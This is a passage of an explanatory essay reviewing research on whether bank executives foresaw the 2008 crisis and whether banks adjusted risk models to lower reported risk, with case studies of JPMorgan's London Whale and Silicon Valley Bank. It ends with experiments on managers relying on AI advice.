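*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2009) covers the chief executives of 95 American banks. At the end of 2006 the average chief executive had $88.1 million in the bank's shares and options, more than ten times a year's pay. The median was $36.3 million. Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had about $1 billion and James Cayne of Bear Stearns had $953 million.

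Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that banks whose chief executives owned little of the bank did worst in the crisis, as they should have if chief executives had been gambling with other people's money. They found some evidence of the opposite. They measured how much each chief executive stood to gain from a 1% rise in the share price (the "delta" that Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú later linked to bank failures). Between July 2007 and December 2008, a bank's shares returned about 10 percentage points less, on average, for each standard deviation increase in its chief executive's delta.

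That result was only weakly significant once the researchers adjusted for the bank's size and earlier performance. Without those adjustments, the difference between the quarter of banks with the most heavily invested chief executives and the quarter with the least invested could easily have been due to chance. The safer conclusion is that a large personal stake did not protect a bank. The published version, *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, adds that banks that paid a larger share of the chief executive's compensation in cash bonuses did no worse than others.

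They then checked whether chief executives had sold their shares in time, following 80 of them from the end of 2006 to the end of 2008, or until they left the job. Most reported no sales apart from those connected with exercising options. On average, the executives started with shares worth $61.5 million and lost $31.5 million, nearly all of it on shares they never sold. The median loss was $5.1 million, well below the average, which was raised by a few very large losses of up to $368 million.

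An executive can also keep the shares and buy protection against a fall in their price. American rules require insiders to report such deals, and the researchers found none by a chief executive in their sample.

This is strong evidence that few chief executives knew in 2007 that their banks were about to collapse. It is weaker evidence about what they had thought earlier, because the trading records start in January 2007, after house prices had peaked and the banks had made most of the bad decisions. The executives were also not entirely free to sell, because some of their shares were still locked up, a large sale by a chief executive can frighten other investors, and selling on inside knowledge is a crime.

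Fahlenbrach and Stulz partly answer this. The average chief executive also held $16.6 million of options and could have exercised them at any time. At the end of 2006 only 12% of the options banks had granted were worthless to exercise, and two years later about 70% were. Someone who expected a crash would have wanted to cash in these options first, although doing so might also have attracted attention.

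### Money they had already taken out

A chief executive who loses $900 million on paper may still have made a lot of money from the bank overall. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) made this point in *The Wages of Failure* about Bear Stearns and Lehman, the two firms that commentators most often cited as proof that executives had been ruined along with their banks. They added up what the top five executives at each firm received between 2000 and 2008, excluding salaries and adjusting for inflation.

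| Top five executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what they had left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Gain | $664 million | $413 million |

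Both teams finished far ahead, while shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their money.

Nearly all of the Bear Stearns team's gain went to Cayne's four colleagues. Cayne received $388 million over the nine years but had started with shares worth $360 million, so he barely came out ahead. He had sold 2.7 million shares by the end of 2007 and still held more than twice as many in March 2008. These remaining shares had been worth $963 million at their peak, and he got $61 million for them.

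The timing of the sales also matters, because executives who sensed a crash coming would probably have sold more as it approached. The yearly figures give these totals for each team.

| Year | Bear Stearns team's net share sales | Lehman team's net share sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $318 million | $93 million |
| 2004 | $162 million | $83 million |
| 2005 | $131 million | $170 million |
| 2006 | $46 million | $167 million |
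| 2007 | $48 million | $116 million |

Bear Stearns' executives cut their sales by about 85% between 2003 and 2006, as the housing boom reached its height. This is hard to square with the idea that they were heading for the exit. Lehman's executives doubled theirs in 2005, and Fuld's own sales rose from $20 million in 2004 to $99 million in 2005 and $109 million in 2006. But Lehman's share price was also rising, and both firms made executives wait five years before selling most of their share awards, so some of what Fuld sold in 2005 was probably pay from 2000. (The Lehman totals for 2003 and 2004 also leave out one of the five executives, whose trades the firm did not yet have to disclose.)

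Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who kept so many shares in 2007 did not expect their firm to fail soon. They argue that executives who regularly sold shares and kept their bonuses had a reason to accept a higher risk of disaster at some unknown later date, but they say they can't tell whether this reason affected any decision.

In *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, Bhagat and Bolton studied the chief executives of fourteen of the largest American financial institutions. Between 2000 and 2008, these executives received $1,771 million from net share sales and $891 million in salaries and cash bonuses, a total of $2,662 million. They lost $2,013 million on their shares in 2008, which was $649 million less than they had received. Bhagat and Bolton took this difference as evidence that pay had encouraged excessive risks and that the losses did not come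 from unforeseeable dangers.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The chief executives come out only $52 million ahead if the count starts in 2002, and $412 million behind if it starts in 2004.

A more serious problem is that very well-paid people will usually pass this test whatever they believe. A chief executive with complete faith in the bank would still have drawn a salary and sold some shares every year. Failing the test doesn't show much either. Goldman Sachs' chief executives ended up $126 million behind by this measure, which would suggest they had faith in their bank, yet Goldman was the firm that cut its mortgage exposure in December 2006.

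Bhagat and Bolton calculated that Fuld lost a net $311 million, while the figures in Bebchuk and colleagues imply a net gain of $222 million. Both can be right because they measure his losses differently. Bhagat and Bolton compared the money he took out with what his shares lost in 2008. Bebchuk and colleagues compared it with what he had owned in 2000, so shares he received later and never sold don't count as a loss.

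Neither sum measures what Fuld stood to gain or lose from a decision in 2006. By then the money from his earlier sales was safe whatever he decided, and he still had about $1 billion at risk. The sales matter more for his earlier decisions, made when he could expect to sell many of his shares before any trouble began.

Bhagat and Bolton also made a more useful comparison between banks, dividing each chief executive's net share sales from 2000 to 2008 by the value of their holdings in 2000. The median was 60% at the fourteen giants, 18% at 49 lenders that later took government rescue money, and 4% at 37 lenders that took none. So by this measure, chief executives sold more at the banks that got into more trouble. They may have known their banks were riskier. The biggest banks may also have handed out more new shares, leaving their chief executives with more to sell relative to what they had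 started with.

The draft's abstract says pay incentives "led to" excessive risk-taking. The published article, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2014), says only that the two "are correlated", which describes the evidence better.

### Sales before house prices peaked

The best evidence that some executives saw trouble coming is from 2005 and early 2006. Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016) chose this period in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis* because of an earlier theory by Marin and Jacques Olivier. In that theory, insiders who know that the shares are overpriced sell early and then stop, partly because selling just before the crash might lead to prosecution. If the theory is right, chief executives who sold little in 2007 may have sold earlier.

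The researchers added up the shares in their own bank that the top five executives at each of 170 American banks sold between January 2005 and March 2006, just before house prices peaked. They expressed this total as a percentage of the bank's market value and subtracted the same figure for 2004. Then they checked whether the increase predicted how the bank's shares did from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 28% a year.

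Where the increase in sales was one standard deviation larger, the bank's annual return was 7.33 percentage points lower. At banks with an above-median share of their assets in property loans, the difference was 13.33 points. There was no clear link at banks with less property lending, or for sales by independent directors or less senior officers. You would expect this pattern if the people who knew most about the riskiest banks had acted on what they knew.

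Insiders' sales between July 2006 and June 2007 did not predict returns in the crisis. Peydró and colleagues therefore see no conflict with Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who looked for sales in a period when insiders would already have stopped selling.

The link became stronger when the researchers left out every sale connected with options. They tested this because banks that were booming on property loans may have given their executives more options, which the executives then exercised and sold for innocent reasons.

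They conclude that top executives understood the risks their banks were taking and were not simply over-optimistic. Several reasons support a more cautious conclusion.

The median team of top executives sold only 0.12% of the bank over those fifteen months. For a bank worth $430 million, the sample median, that comes to about $500,000 shared among up to five people. Executives who expected a disaster would surely have sold more, unless they were very afraid of attracting attention.

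There was also no general rush to sell. The average executive team sold 0.29% of its bank in the fifteen months before the peak. That was 0.04 percentage points more than in the twelve months of 2004, but a slightly slower monthly rate. The study therefore shows differences between banks, and doesn't show that bankers as a group were trying to get rid of their shares.

The link was also weak, with changes in executives' sales alone accounting for under 5% of the variation in banks' returns during the crisis. After the researchers adjusted for the bank's size, debt and other features, the 7.33 points fell to about 6 and the 13.33 points to about 10, though both remained statistically significant. Another economist, Peter Cziraki, studied about half as many banks and found no link between insiders' trades in 2005 and returns in the crisis. Peydró and colleagues attributed this to his different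 sample and methods.

The oddest finding is that the executives who had sold the most shares did not afterwards reduce their bank's debt, property lending or dividends any more than other executives did. If they understood the danger, they protected themselves and left the bank exposed, as the principal-agent account would predict. Peydró and colleagues suggest that a bank can't change strategy quickly, that no manager wants to be the first to cut back, or that the executives lacked the power to change the bank's strategy. But many of them may not have expected a crash, and may simply have thought the shares were expensive.

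### The homes of securitisation managers

Bankers' holdings of their employer's shares are hard to interpret, because loyalty, company rules and the law all affect when they sell. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked at homes, which bankers could buy and sell as they liked. The researchers took 400 names from the registration list for the mortgage securities industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors who created, traded or invested in these securities. Public records showed which homes they had owned and when they had bought and sold them.

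Wealthy people buy houses for many reasons, so the researchers needed comparison groups. They chose 400 analysts who worked for similar firms, also received bonuses, and covered large companies outside homebuilding. They also chose 400 lawyers of similar age and location who didn't practise property law. If the securitisation managers had known that a housing crash was coming, they should have sold more homes than these groups, or at least bought fewer.

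| | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of second or more expensive homes in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Effect of buying and selling homes on the value of their wealth, 2000–2010 | −3.8% | −2.0% | −2.0% |

The managers did the opposite of what an informed person would have done. The last row compares the results of each group's actual purchases and sales with what would have happened if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000. After adjusting for age, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. The gap between the managers and the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

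Managers at firms that created and sold mortgage securities, the people you would most suspect of knowing that the securities were bad, lost 7.2% by trading homes, while those who worked for investors lost 1.6%. Managers at the firms that did worst in the crisis, such as Lehman and the mortgage lender Countrywide, also did worse with their own homes than managers at the firms that did best.

The managers had more money to spend during the boom, but they also spent slightly more relative to their income. The average income of those who bought homes rose from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, while the average price of the homes they bought rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. Someone who foresaw a housing crash would also have expected a career in mortgage securities to become much less lucrative, and would have bought a cheaper house relative to their income. The managers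 sold many of these homes between 2007 and 2009, often after leaving or losing their jobs, so they had probably expected the boom to last.

The managers didn't try to pass the risk to their lenders either. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the other groups did, and they were no more likely than the analysts to buy in states where a lender can't pursue a borrower who defaults.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so a few managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, although this was difficult and expensive for an individual. A more important limit is that the managers were not subprime borrowers. Their home purchases show what they thought of house prices in wealthy areas, and a manager could consider homes there a safe investment while knowing that the loans in a particular security were bad. Lawsuits after the crash produced emails in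 which people who created CDOs called mortgage securities garbage, but someone could have held that view and still bought a beach house without contradiction.

### How all of this can be true

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing people of different ranks. A chief executive might know about the condition of the whole bank but little about any one security, while the reverse might be true of a securitisation manager.

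The banks were different too. The median bank in the sample used by Peydró and colleagues had $2.2 billion in assets, about half of them in property loans, whereas the median in Fahlenbrach and Stulz had $15.5 billion. An executive at a small bank that lends to local builders can tell from half-finished houses that something is wrong, without using a risk model such as a Gaussian copula, and the model can do little to obscure the problem. So even if executives at these smaller banks did see trouble coming, it doesn't follow that anyone at Citigroup or UBS recognized the flaws in a CDO model.

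Selling also has an innocent explanation. Executives receive new shares every year and their jobs depend on the same company, so any sensible adviser would tell them to sell some shares and buy something else, even if the bank were sound. Over nine years, chief executives at the fourteen giant banks sold shares 2,048 times and bought them on the open market 73 times, according to Bhagat and Bolton. Most of them can't have been expecting a crash throughout that period.

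Trades alone often don't show why an executive sold. In 2007 Angelo Mozilo, the head of Countrywide, reported more than thirty times that he had exercised 70,000 options and immediately sold 70,000 shares. Such regular sales might have been part of a routine plan to diversify or a careful way of getting out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Mozilo of insider trading in 2009, relying partly on emails in which he had criticised Countrywide's loans. He settled the following year without admitting wrongdoing.

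It also matters whether an executive foresaw a collapse or only a risk of one. Suppose that over the next year a bank's shares will either rise by 20% or become worthless, and the only alternative is cash that earns nothing. Suppose too that the executive is moderately cautious, so that doubling his or her wealth would be exactly as good as halving it would be bad. If the executive thinks the chance of a collapse is p, the best share of wealth to leave in the bank is

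1 − 6p

| Executive's estimate of the chance of collapse within a year | Share of wealth to leave in the bank |
|---|---|
| 1% | 94% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 17% or more | Nothing |

Suppose an executive holds $100 million of a bank's shares and knows that the bank is very dangerous, putting its chance of collapse at 10%. The executive should sell $60 million of the shares and keep $40 million, which will be lost if the bank fails. After a failure, Bebchuk and colleagues would find that this executive had cashed out more than was left at the end, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz would find that the same executive had lost a fortune.

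Executives' large losses therefore show that they didn't think a collapse was likely, but not that they thought their banks were safe.

### What a shareholding can't show about a model

Executives who kept their shares didn't necessarily trust their risk models. The value of a bank's shares depends on the whole bank, including its branches, credit cards and name. An executive could have doubted every CDO valuation the bank produced and kept the shares because CDOs seemed a small part of the business. If Prince really hadn't known about Citigroup's super-senior positions, his decision to keep his shares can't have reflected his opinion of the model behind them.

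Executives who used the model as cover, or believed in it because that suited them, could also have kept their shares. The losses are good evidence only against the claim that executives knew the model was badly wrong, expected the bank to fail soon and stayed for the bonuses.

Large stakes should have given executives a strong reason to check the models. An executive with $88 million at risk had far more to gain from finding a serious mistake than most of the people who ran the calculations. If such executives didn't check, they may have thought that someone competent already had, or they may not have wanted to know. Indifference to losses that would fall on others probably wasn't the only reason.

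LTCM's partners come closest to a clear case of trust in risk models, because they understood their models and had their own money in the fund. At the end of 1997, the fund returned about $2.7 billion to outside investors, but the partners left their own money in. According to the usual accounts, they had about $1.9 billion in the fund at the start of 1998, which was most of their wealth and about 40% of the fund's capital. They had lost nearly all of it by the end of September.

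LTCM's partners had their own money at risk as well as other people's, and they weren't looking for an excuse. But their stake could reflect confidence in the fund's trades as well as trust in its risk model. LTCM bought assets it thought were underpriced and sold similar ones it thought were overpriced, expecting the prices to converge. A partner could be confident that they would eventually converge without trusting the model's estimate of how much the fund might lose in the meantime.

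The fund's borrowing is better evidence of trust in that estimate. At the start of 1998 LTCM held about $125 billion of assets on less than $5 billion of capital, so a fall of about 4% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. Partners who were sure of their trades but feared large temporary losses would have borrowed much less.

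## Whether banks adjusted models to get the numbers they wanted

LTCM's partners borrowed as if their estimate of possible losses was right. Someone who changes a model because its answer is inconvenient doesn't trust it in that way. So the changes banks made to their models, like what bankers did with their own money, are evidence of whether executives trusted the models or used them as cover.

An honest risk manager should correct a model that is wrong, so changing a model isn't suspicious in itself. But honest corrections should sometimes raise the estimate of risk and sometimes lower it, and a shortage of capital shouldn't affect which they do.

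### What a lower number saves

The Basle Committee's formula multiplies a bank's average VaR by at least three, so a bank that takes $1 million off its VaR usually needs $3 million less capital. Regulators discourage banks from reporting too little risk by backtesting, which means counting the days in the past year on which a bank lost more than its one-day 99% VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three of these "exceptions" in about 250 trading days.

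A bank with up to four exceptions is in the "green zone" and keeps the multiplier of three. Five to nine put it in the "yellow zone", with a higher multiplier and closer scrutiny. Ten or more put it in the "red zone", where the multiplier is four.

The table shows the choices open to a bank whose true average VaR is $80 million, if its daily profits and losses follow a bell curve.

| VaR the bank reports | Capital charge in the green zone | Expected exceptions in a year | Chance of staying in the green zone |
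|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million (accurate) | $240 million | 2.5 | 89% |
| $72 million (10% too low) | $216 million | 4.5 | 52% |
| $60 million (25% too low) | $180 million | 10 | 2% |

Regulators would almost certainly catch the bank that reports $60 million, but even at a multiplier of four, its charge would only rise to $240 million, the same charge an honest bank would have faced from the start. In the meantime, the bank would have held up to $60 million less capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, point out that this delay is worth most to a bank short of capital, because it may be able to raise money more cheaply later.

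Backtesting works much less well for ordinary loans, as Colliard (2013) explains in *Rational blinders*. Regulators want banks to hold enough capital to cover a year's loan losses with 99.9% probability. A bank that held only enough for 99% would be ten times as likely as intended to have losses exceed its capital. Regulators who only counted the years when this happened would still wait a hundred years, on average, to see the first one.

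### Banks that were short of capital

Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from some of the largest banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Banks averaged only 0.54 exceptions a quarter, and an accurate model should produce 0.63.

Exceptions are a good measure because they shouldn't depend on how much risk a bank takes. If their models are accurate, a reckless bank will have a higher VaR than a cautious one, but both should lose more than their VaR on one day in a hundred. The researchers also allowed for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected every bank in the same quarter.

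Honest error could still produce the same pattern. If a bank's model failed to predict the crisis, the bank would have lost money and its capital would have fallen. It would then have had more exceptions because its model was still bad.

Begley and colleagues tried to separate incentives from model quality by comparing banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions has a stronger reason to avoid another than a bank with five, which already faces much of the penalty. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just under it. One extra exception is unlikely to mean that a bank's model is five times worse, so they attribute the difference to incentives.

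This evidence is good but not conclusive. Exceptions averaged 1.52 a quarter in 2007–2009 but only 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 0.15 in 2010–2013, so most banks near the line were probably there because of the crisis. Large losses also tend to come in clusters, and a bank that has just crossed the line may be in the middle of one. However, the link between low capital and exceptions remained after controlling for a bank's earlier exceptions.

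From 2002 to 2006, banks had exceptions at about a seventh of the expected rate, so their VaR figures were, if anything, too high for the calm markets of the time. Colliard cites three earlier studies that also found banks' reported VaRs too conservative. An executive who checked the backtests in 2006 would have seen a model that looked cautious, which was a reasonable basis for trusting it.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, by Plosser and Santos (2018), makes an even cleaner comparison, using syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. Since the borrower is the same, banks with honest and accurate models should report similar risks. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risks, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks. The effect was greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate is likely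 to save the most capital or be hardest to challenge.

### How to get a lower number without breaking the rules

Banks can lower their VaR by choosing among methods that regulators allow. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines three such choices at 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019.

| What the bank must decide | Option that gave a higher VaR | How much higher |
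|---|---|---|
| How to generate possible losses | Simulating random market movements (the Monte Carlo method), instead of other methods such as replaying past price changes | 10% |
| How to calculate a ten-day VaR | Multiplying the one-day VaR by √10, instead of calculating ten-day losses directly | 13% |
| How much past data to use | More than the required minimum of one year | 50% |

Banks with low equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. They were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation or more than the minimum amount of data, which suggests that they wanted lower VaR numbers. They were also less likely to calculate ten-day losses directly, but this suggests the opposite, because the researchers' own estimate implies that the alternative gives a higher VaR.

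Banks can have innocent reasons for some of these choices. Replaying past prices is simpler than Monte Carlo simulation and easier to explain, and many banks have switched to it. A struggling bank may also have less money to spend on elaborate models. But Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) add in the published version of the study that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk while reporting less of it. If these banks had only wanted a simpler method, you wouldn't expect the errors to favor them so much.

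Mariathasan and colleagues found that, except when markets were volatile, the lower risk figures didn't lead to frequent exceptions and penalties. An executive could have defended any of these methods to a regulator, so they may have given executives cover as well as saving capital.

Sizova (2021), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, collected the changes that 19 banks reported making to their models between 2002 and 2016. Banks were slightly more likely to report changes that raised their capital requirements, which counts against the idea that they only made changes that lowered them. But a bank has more reason to publicise a change that makes it look careful, and the models that raised requirements performed worse afterwards.

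All these studies compare banks, so they don't show whether a chief executive, a risk manager or a quant chose the lower number. Official investigations of two later failures give much more detail about the people involved.

### JPMorgan's new VaR model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The trader Bruno Iksil, nicknamed the "London Whale", had built up the position at the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of spare deposits. That January, the office had adopted a new VaR model that halved its reported risk.

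The trading side requested the new model, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio, asked the quant Patrick Hagan to design it. Hagan had never designed a VaR model for a bank to use, but he was already working on related models for calculating capital requirements. He told the investigators that those earlier models were meant to produce lower figures, because he and the traders thought the bank's standard model overstated their risk.

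In December 2011 Martin-Artajo sent Ina Drew, the head of the office, a plan to cut its risk-weighted assets, the total that regulators use to set capital requirements, by $13 billion. Changes to models would account for $7 billion of the cut, including $0.5 billion from VaR, and shrinking the portfolio would account for only $2 billion.

On 16 January 2012 the office went over its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. A week later, risk staff asked Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The staff said an "improved" model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44%, and both men approved the increase.

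The bank approved the model on 30 January. The new model cut the office's latest VaR from $132 million, which was $37 million over its usual limit, to $66 million, which was $29 million below it. The bank did not follow a recommendation to lower the limit to $70 million to match the new model. By the end of March the traders had tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion. On 6 April the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million, while the old one would have put it at $192 million.

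The bank said it changed the model to comply with new Basel rules and because the old model was too conservative. The second reason had some support. Hagan pointed out that the bank hadn't lost more than its 95% VaR on any day in the previous year, although with an accurate model it would have expected about a dozen such days. But the whole bank's results were weak evidence about one portfolio, especially one that traders were rapidly enlarging.

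Hagan may well have been sincere. He had written that his method would generally produce higher figures, and he mouthed "wow" when the investigators told him about the 50% drop. Some of the drop came from mistakes. Hagan had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand, and JPMorgan's own inquiry found that a calculation error had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility.

Martin-Artajo's behaviour is harder to explain as a search for accuracy. He told Hagan to "keep the pressure on" the staff checking the model. When a different model produced an unwelcome result a few weeks later, he and his colleagues fought it.

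That model estimated how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. In early March the bank's central quants estimated this loss at $6.3 billion, close to the eventual loss. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, told Martin-Artajo that the numbers looked like "garbage", by which he later said he meant unreliable. Achilles Macris, another senior member of the office, wrote to Martin-Artajo that "we need to win on the methodology". Hagan then proposed dividing the positions between two capital calculations in whatever way gave the lowest total, and a colleague advised him not to put such things in email.

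The office therefore hurried through a model that halved its estimated risk and resisted one that showed its risk rising sharply. People who deferred to models would have taken both seriously. The traders seem to have trusted their own judgment and wanted models whose results matched it. They may have sincerely thought the portfolio was fairly safe, but that belief would have come from self-confidence or self-interest, not from trust in a model.

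Their superiors differed in how much they knew. Drew had seen the plan to get more than half of the reduction from model changes. When the investigators asked why the bank hadn't lowered the VaR limit too, she replied that "models get changed all the time". Dimon knew about the breach and the expected 44% cut, but said he couldn't remember the details of approving the higher limit. He told the investigators he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers. In June 2012 he testified that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk. Later that month JPMorgan told Senate staff that it had not changed the model for that purpose.

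### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as the technology companies it served deposited money raised from investors. It put most of this money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank measured this risk by estimating how much the value of its equity would fall if rates rose by one or two percentage points.

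The model's result depended heavily on how long the bank expected depositors to stay. If depositors will leave their money at a low interest rate for years, their deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. A one-point rise in interest rates would cut the value of the assets by $5 billion. If the bank assumes that depositors will stay for a few years, its model might show an offsetting gain of $2.7 billion on the deposits, and the value of its equity would fall by 23%. If it assumes that they will stay much longer, the gain might be $4.05 billion and the fall only 9.5%. The bank would look much safer even though only its assumption about depositors had changed.

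SVB changed its model's assumptions about deposits in April 2022. The bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of SVB's failure. The review concluded that SVB made the change to deal with the breach instead of managing the risk.

*FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, by bankregblog, describes more specific allegations by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the American agency that takes over failed banks. SVB's policy was that a one-point rise in interest rates should reduce the value of its equity by no more than 10%. The FDIC alleges that managers began discussing a change to the model in 2021 and hired a consultant to advise on it. In January 2022 the board's risk committee received a report that proposed dealing with the problem "through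 deposit modeling". The bank then raised the length of time it assumed deposits would stay from 5.5 years to 12. According to the FDIC, the chief financial officer insisted on the change, and nobody on the risk committee or the responsible management committee objected.

SVB based the new assumption on the consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve reviewers thought this was poor support, in a passage bankregblog quotes. SVB's deposits had grown too recently to provide much history, its customers were unusual, and depositors tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. Customers withdrew money during 2022 as rates rose. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank failed the next morning.

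Pay and short-term profit gave the managers a reason to prefer the longer assumption. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk. SVB had also been removing its hedges against rising interest rates. In a March 2022 text message, the chief financial officer told the board chair that closing some of them would bring a gain of about $55 million and add $19 million to that year's interest income.

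But the managers may not have thought that rising rates were a threat. In the first half of 2022, SVB expected them to increase its interest income, and it didn't tell supervisors until October that it expected a decline in the fourth quarter. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes managers who concentrated on short-term measures of risk and on profits. The long-term measure could have looked like a false alarm to managers who were watching the current year's income.

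This explanation is less convincing because SVB changed more than one model. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a sudden loss of funding. It arranged some extra funding, but also switched to less conservative assumptions. A manager who sincerely disagreed with one model could have had a good reason for changing it, but SVB failed two different tests and relaxed the assumptions of both, which makes it more likely that managers wanted to pass.

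Courts haven't yet decided whether the FDIC's allegations are true. When the agency sued six former executives and eleven former directors in January 2025, lawyers for the former chief risk officer called it "outrageous" to include her and said she had given sound advice before stepping down in April 2022 (Claims Journal, 2025). A federal judge allowed the case to proceed that October, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). The ruling means only that the allegations are detailed enough for a lawsuit.

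### Which number the executives trusted

A bank that reports a low risk figure to its regulators may use a more accurate one itself. In Colliard's theory, banks know the true risk of their loans but report a more optimistic model so they can hold less capital. They still use the true model to calculate their expected profits. If banks behave like this, low reported figures show that they were gaming the rules, but are weak evidence of whether executives trusted the models they used to run the bank.

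One of Plosser and Santos's results fits this theory. Risk estimates explained less about loan prices at low-capital banks than at better-capitalised ones. You would expect this if lenders left some of what they knew about borrowers out of their reports.

Colliard also suggests that a bank may not need a second model. Once losses are large enough to make the bank fail, its shareholders can't lose any more. If the bank would fail when 10% of its loans defaulted, shareholders would lose the same amount whether 20% or 40% defaulted. Managers acting for the shareholders could therefore use the optimistic model themselves without caring whether it was right about the worst outcomes. The principal-agent account predicts this kind of reliance.

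The separate-numbers defence doesn't work for JPMorgan or SVB, because both changed models used for their internal limits. JPMorgan also published its 95% VaR in its quarterly reports, but it didn't need regulators' approval for the model. In each case, staff loosened a control that the bank's own managers were supposed to use to judge when to stop taking risk.

A better defence is that an executive can sincerely trust a number that subordinates have adjusted. JPMorgan had hundreds of VaR models, and Dimon couldn't check them all. We can therefore infer little about his attitude to the models from that of the traders, just as we can infer little about what chief executives thought of the Gaussian copula from their quants' doubts about it.

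But the defence is weaker when the executive knows the number is about to change. Dimon's staff had told him that a new model would cut the office's VaR by 44% just as the office was breaching its limit. If he trusted the old model, he had a reason to ask which of the two was wrong. His account suggests he trusted his risk managers and gave little thought to either model. SVB's risk committee has even less of a defence if the FDIC is right, because the report the committee received openly proposed using the model to deal with the problem.

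Executives' trust can also encourage their staff to adjust the numbers, since staff have less to fear if nobody is likely to ask how they got them. At JPMorgan, asking Hagan why his model gave lower figures than the old one might have been enough to expose the problem. He told the investigators that he didn't know exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model.

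## Experiments on managers who take advice from AI

Jamie Dimon relied on his risk managers when he approved a higher VaR limit. An executive can now ask an AI system instead. Researchers have begun to test whether managers trust such advice too much and whether they use it to escape blame. Experiments can separate trust from blame avoidance better than the records of failed banks can, because researchers can give two groups of managers the same advice and change only its apparent source.

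### Trust in an AI forecast

The most direct evidence on executives' trust comes from a Harvard Business Review article (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025). Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price, then either discussed the question with peers or consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

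One share price is a poor test of accuracy because every forecast is compared with the same outcome. Suppose all the executives start by forecasting $150, then the ChatGPT group moves up to $155 and the peer group moves down to $145. ChatGPT will seem to have made forecasts worse if the price turns out to be $140, and the peers will seem to have done so if it turns out to be $160.

The rise in confidence is better evidence of misplaced trust. A search for cover does not easily explain it, since an executive who only wants an excuse can quote ChatGPT without feeling more confident in the forecast.

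Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because ChatGPT relies on historical trends, people defer to a source that seems authoritative, and a chatbot lacks the emotional caution that a person might feel about a soaring share price. Reliance on historical trends also misled the analysts who assessed mortgage CDOs. But some of the difference may have come from the peer group. People who have to defend a forecast in front of colleagues may become cautious whether or not the alternative is a chatbot.

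The experiment tested the effect of consulting a chatbot, not the effect of hearing one argue for a particular course of action. It therefore provides little evidence of how far a persuasive AI advisor could sway an executive who had doubts.

Trust in an AI system's ability only partly explains why people delegate work to it. In *AI Delegation Is a Management Choice, Not a Capability Test*, Buteau describes an experiment that gave company founders either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI. Compared with the pessimistic information, the optimistic information raised their estimates of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to let AI work alone by about 4. But founders with similar beliefs about AI still differed widely in how much they would delegate.

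### An AI system with a job title

Some companies now give AI systems names and job descriptions and list them on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this changes how carefully managers check the AI's work. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its charts.

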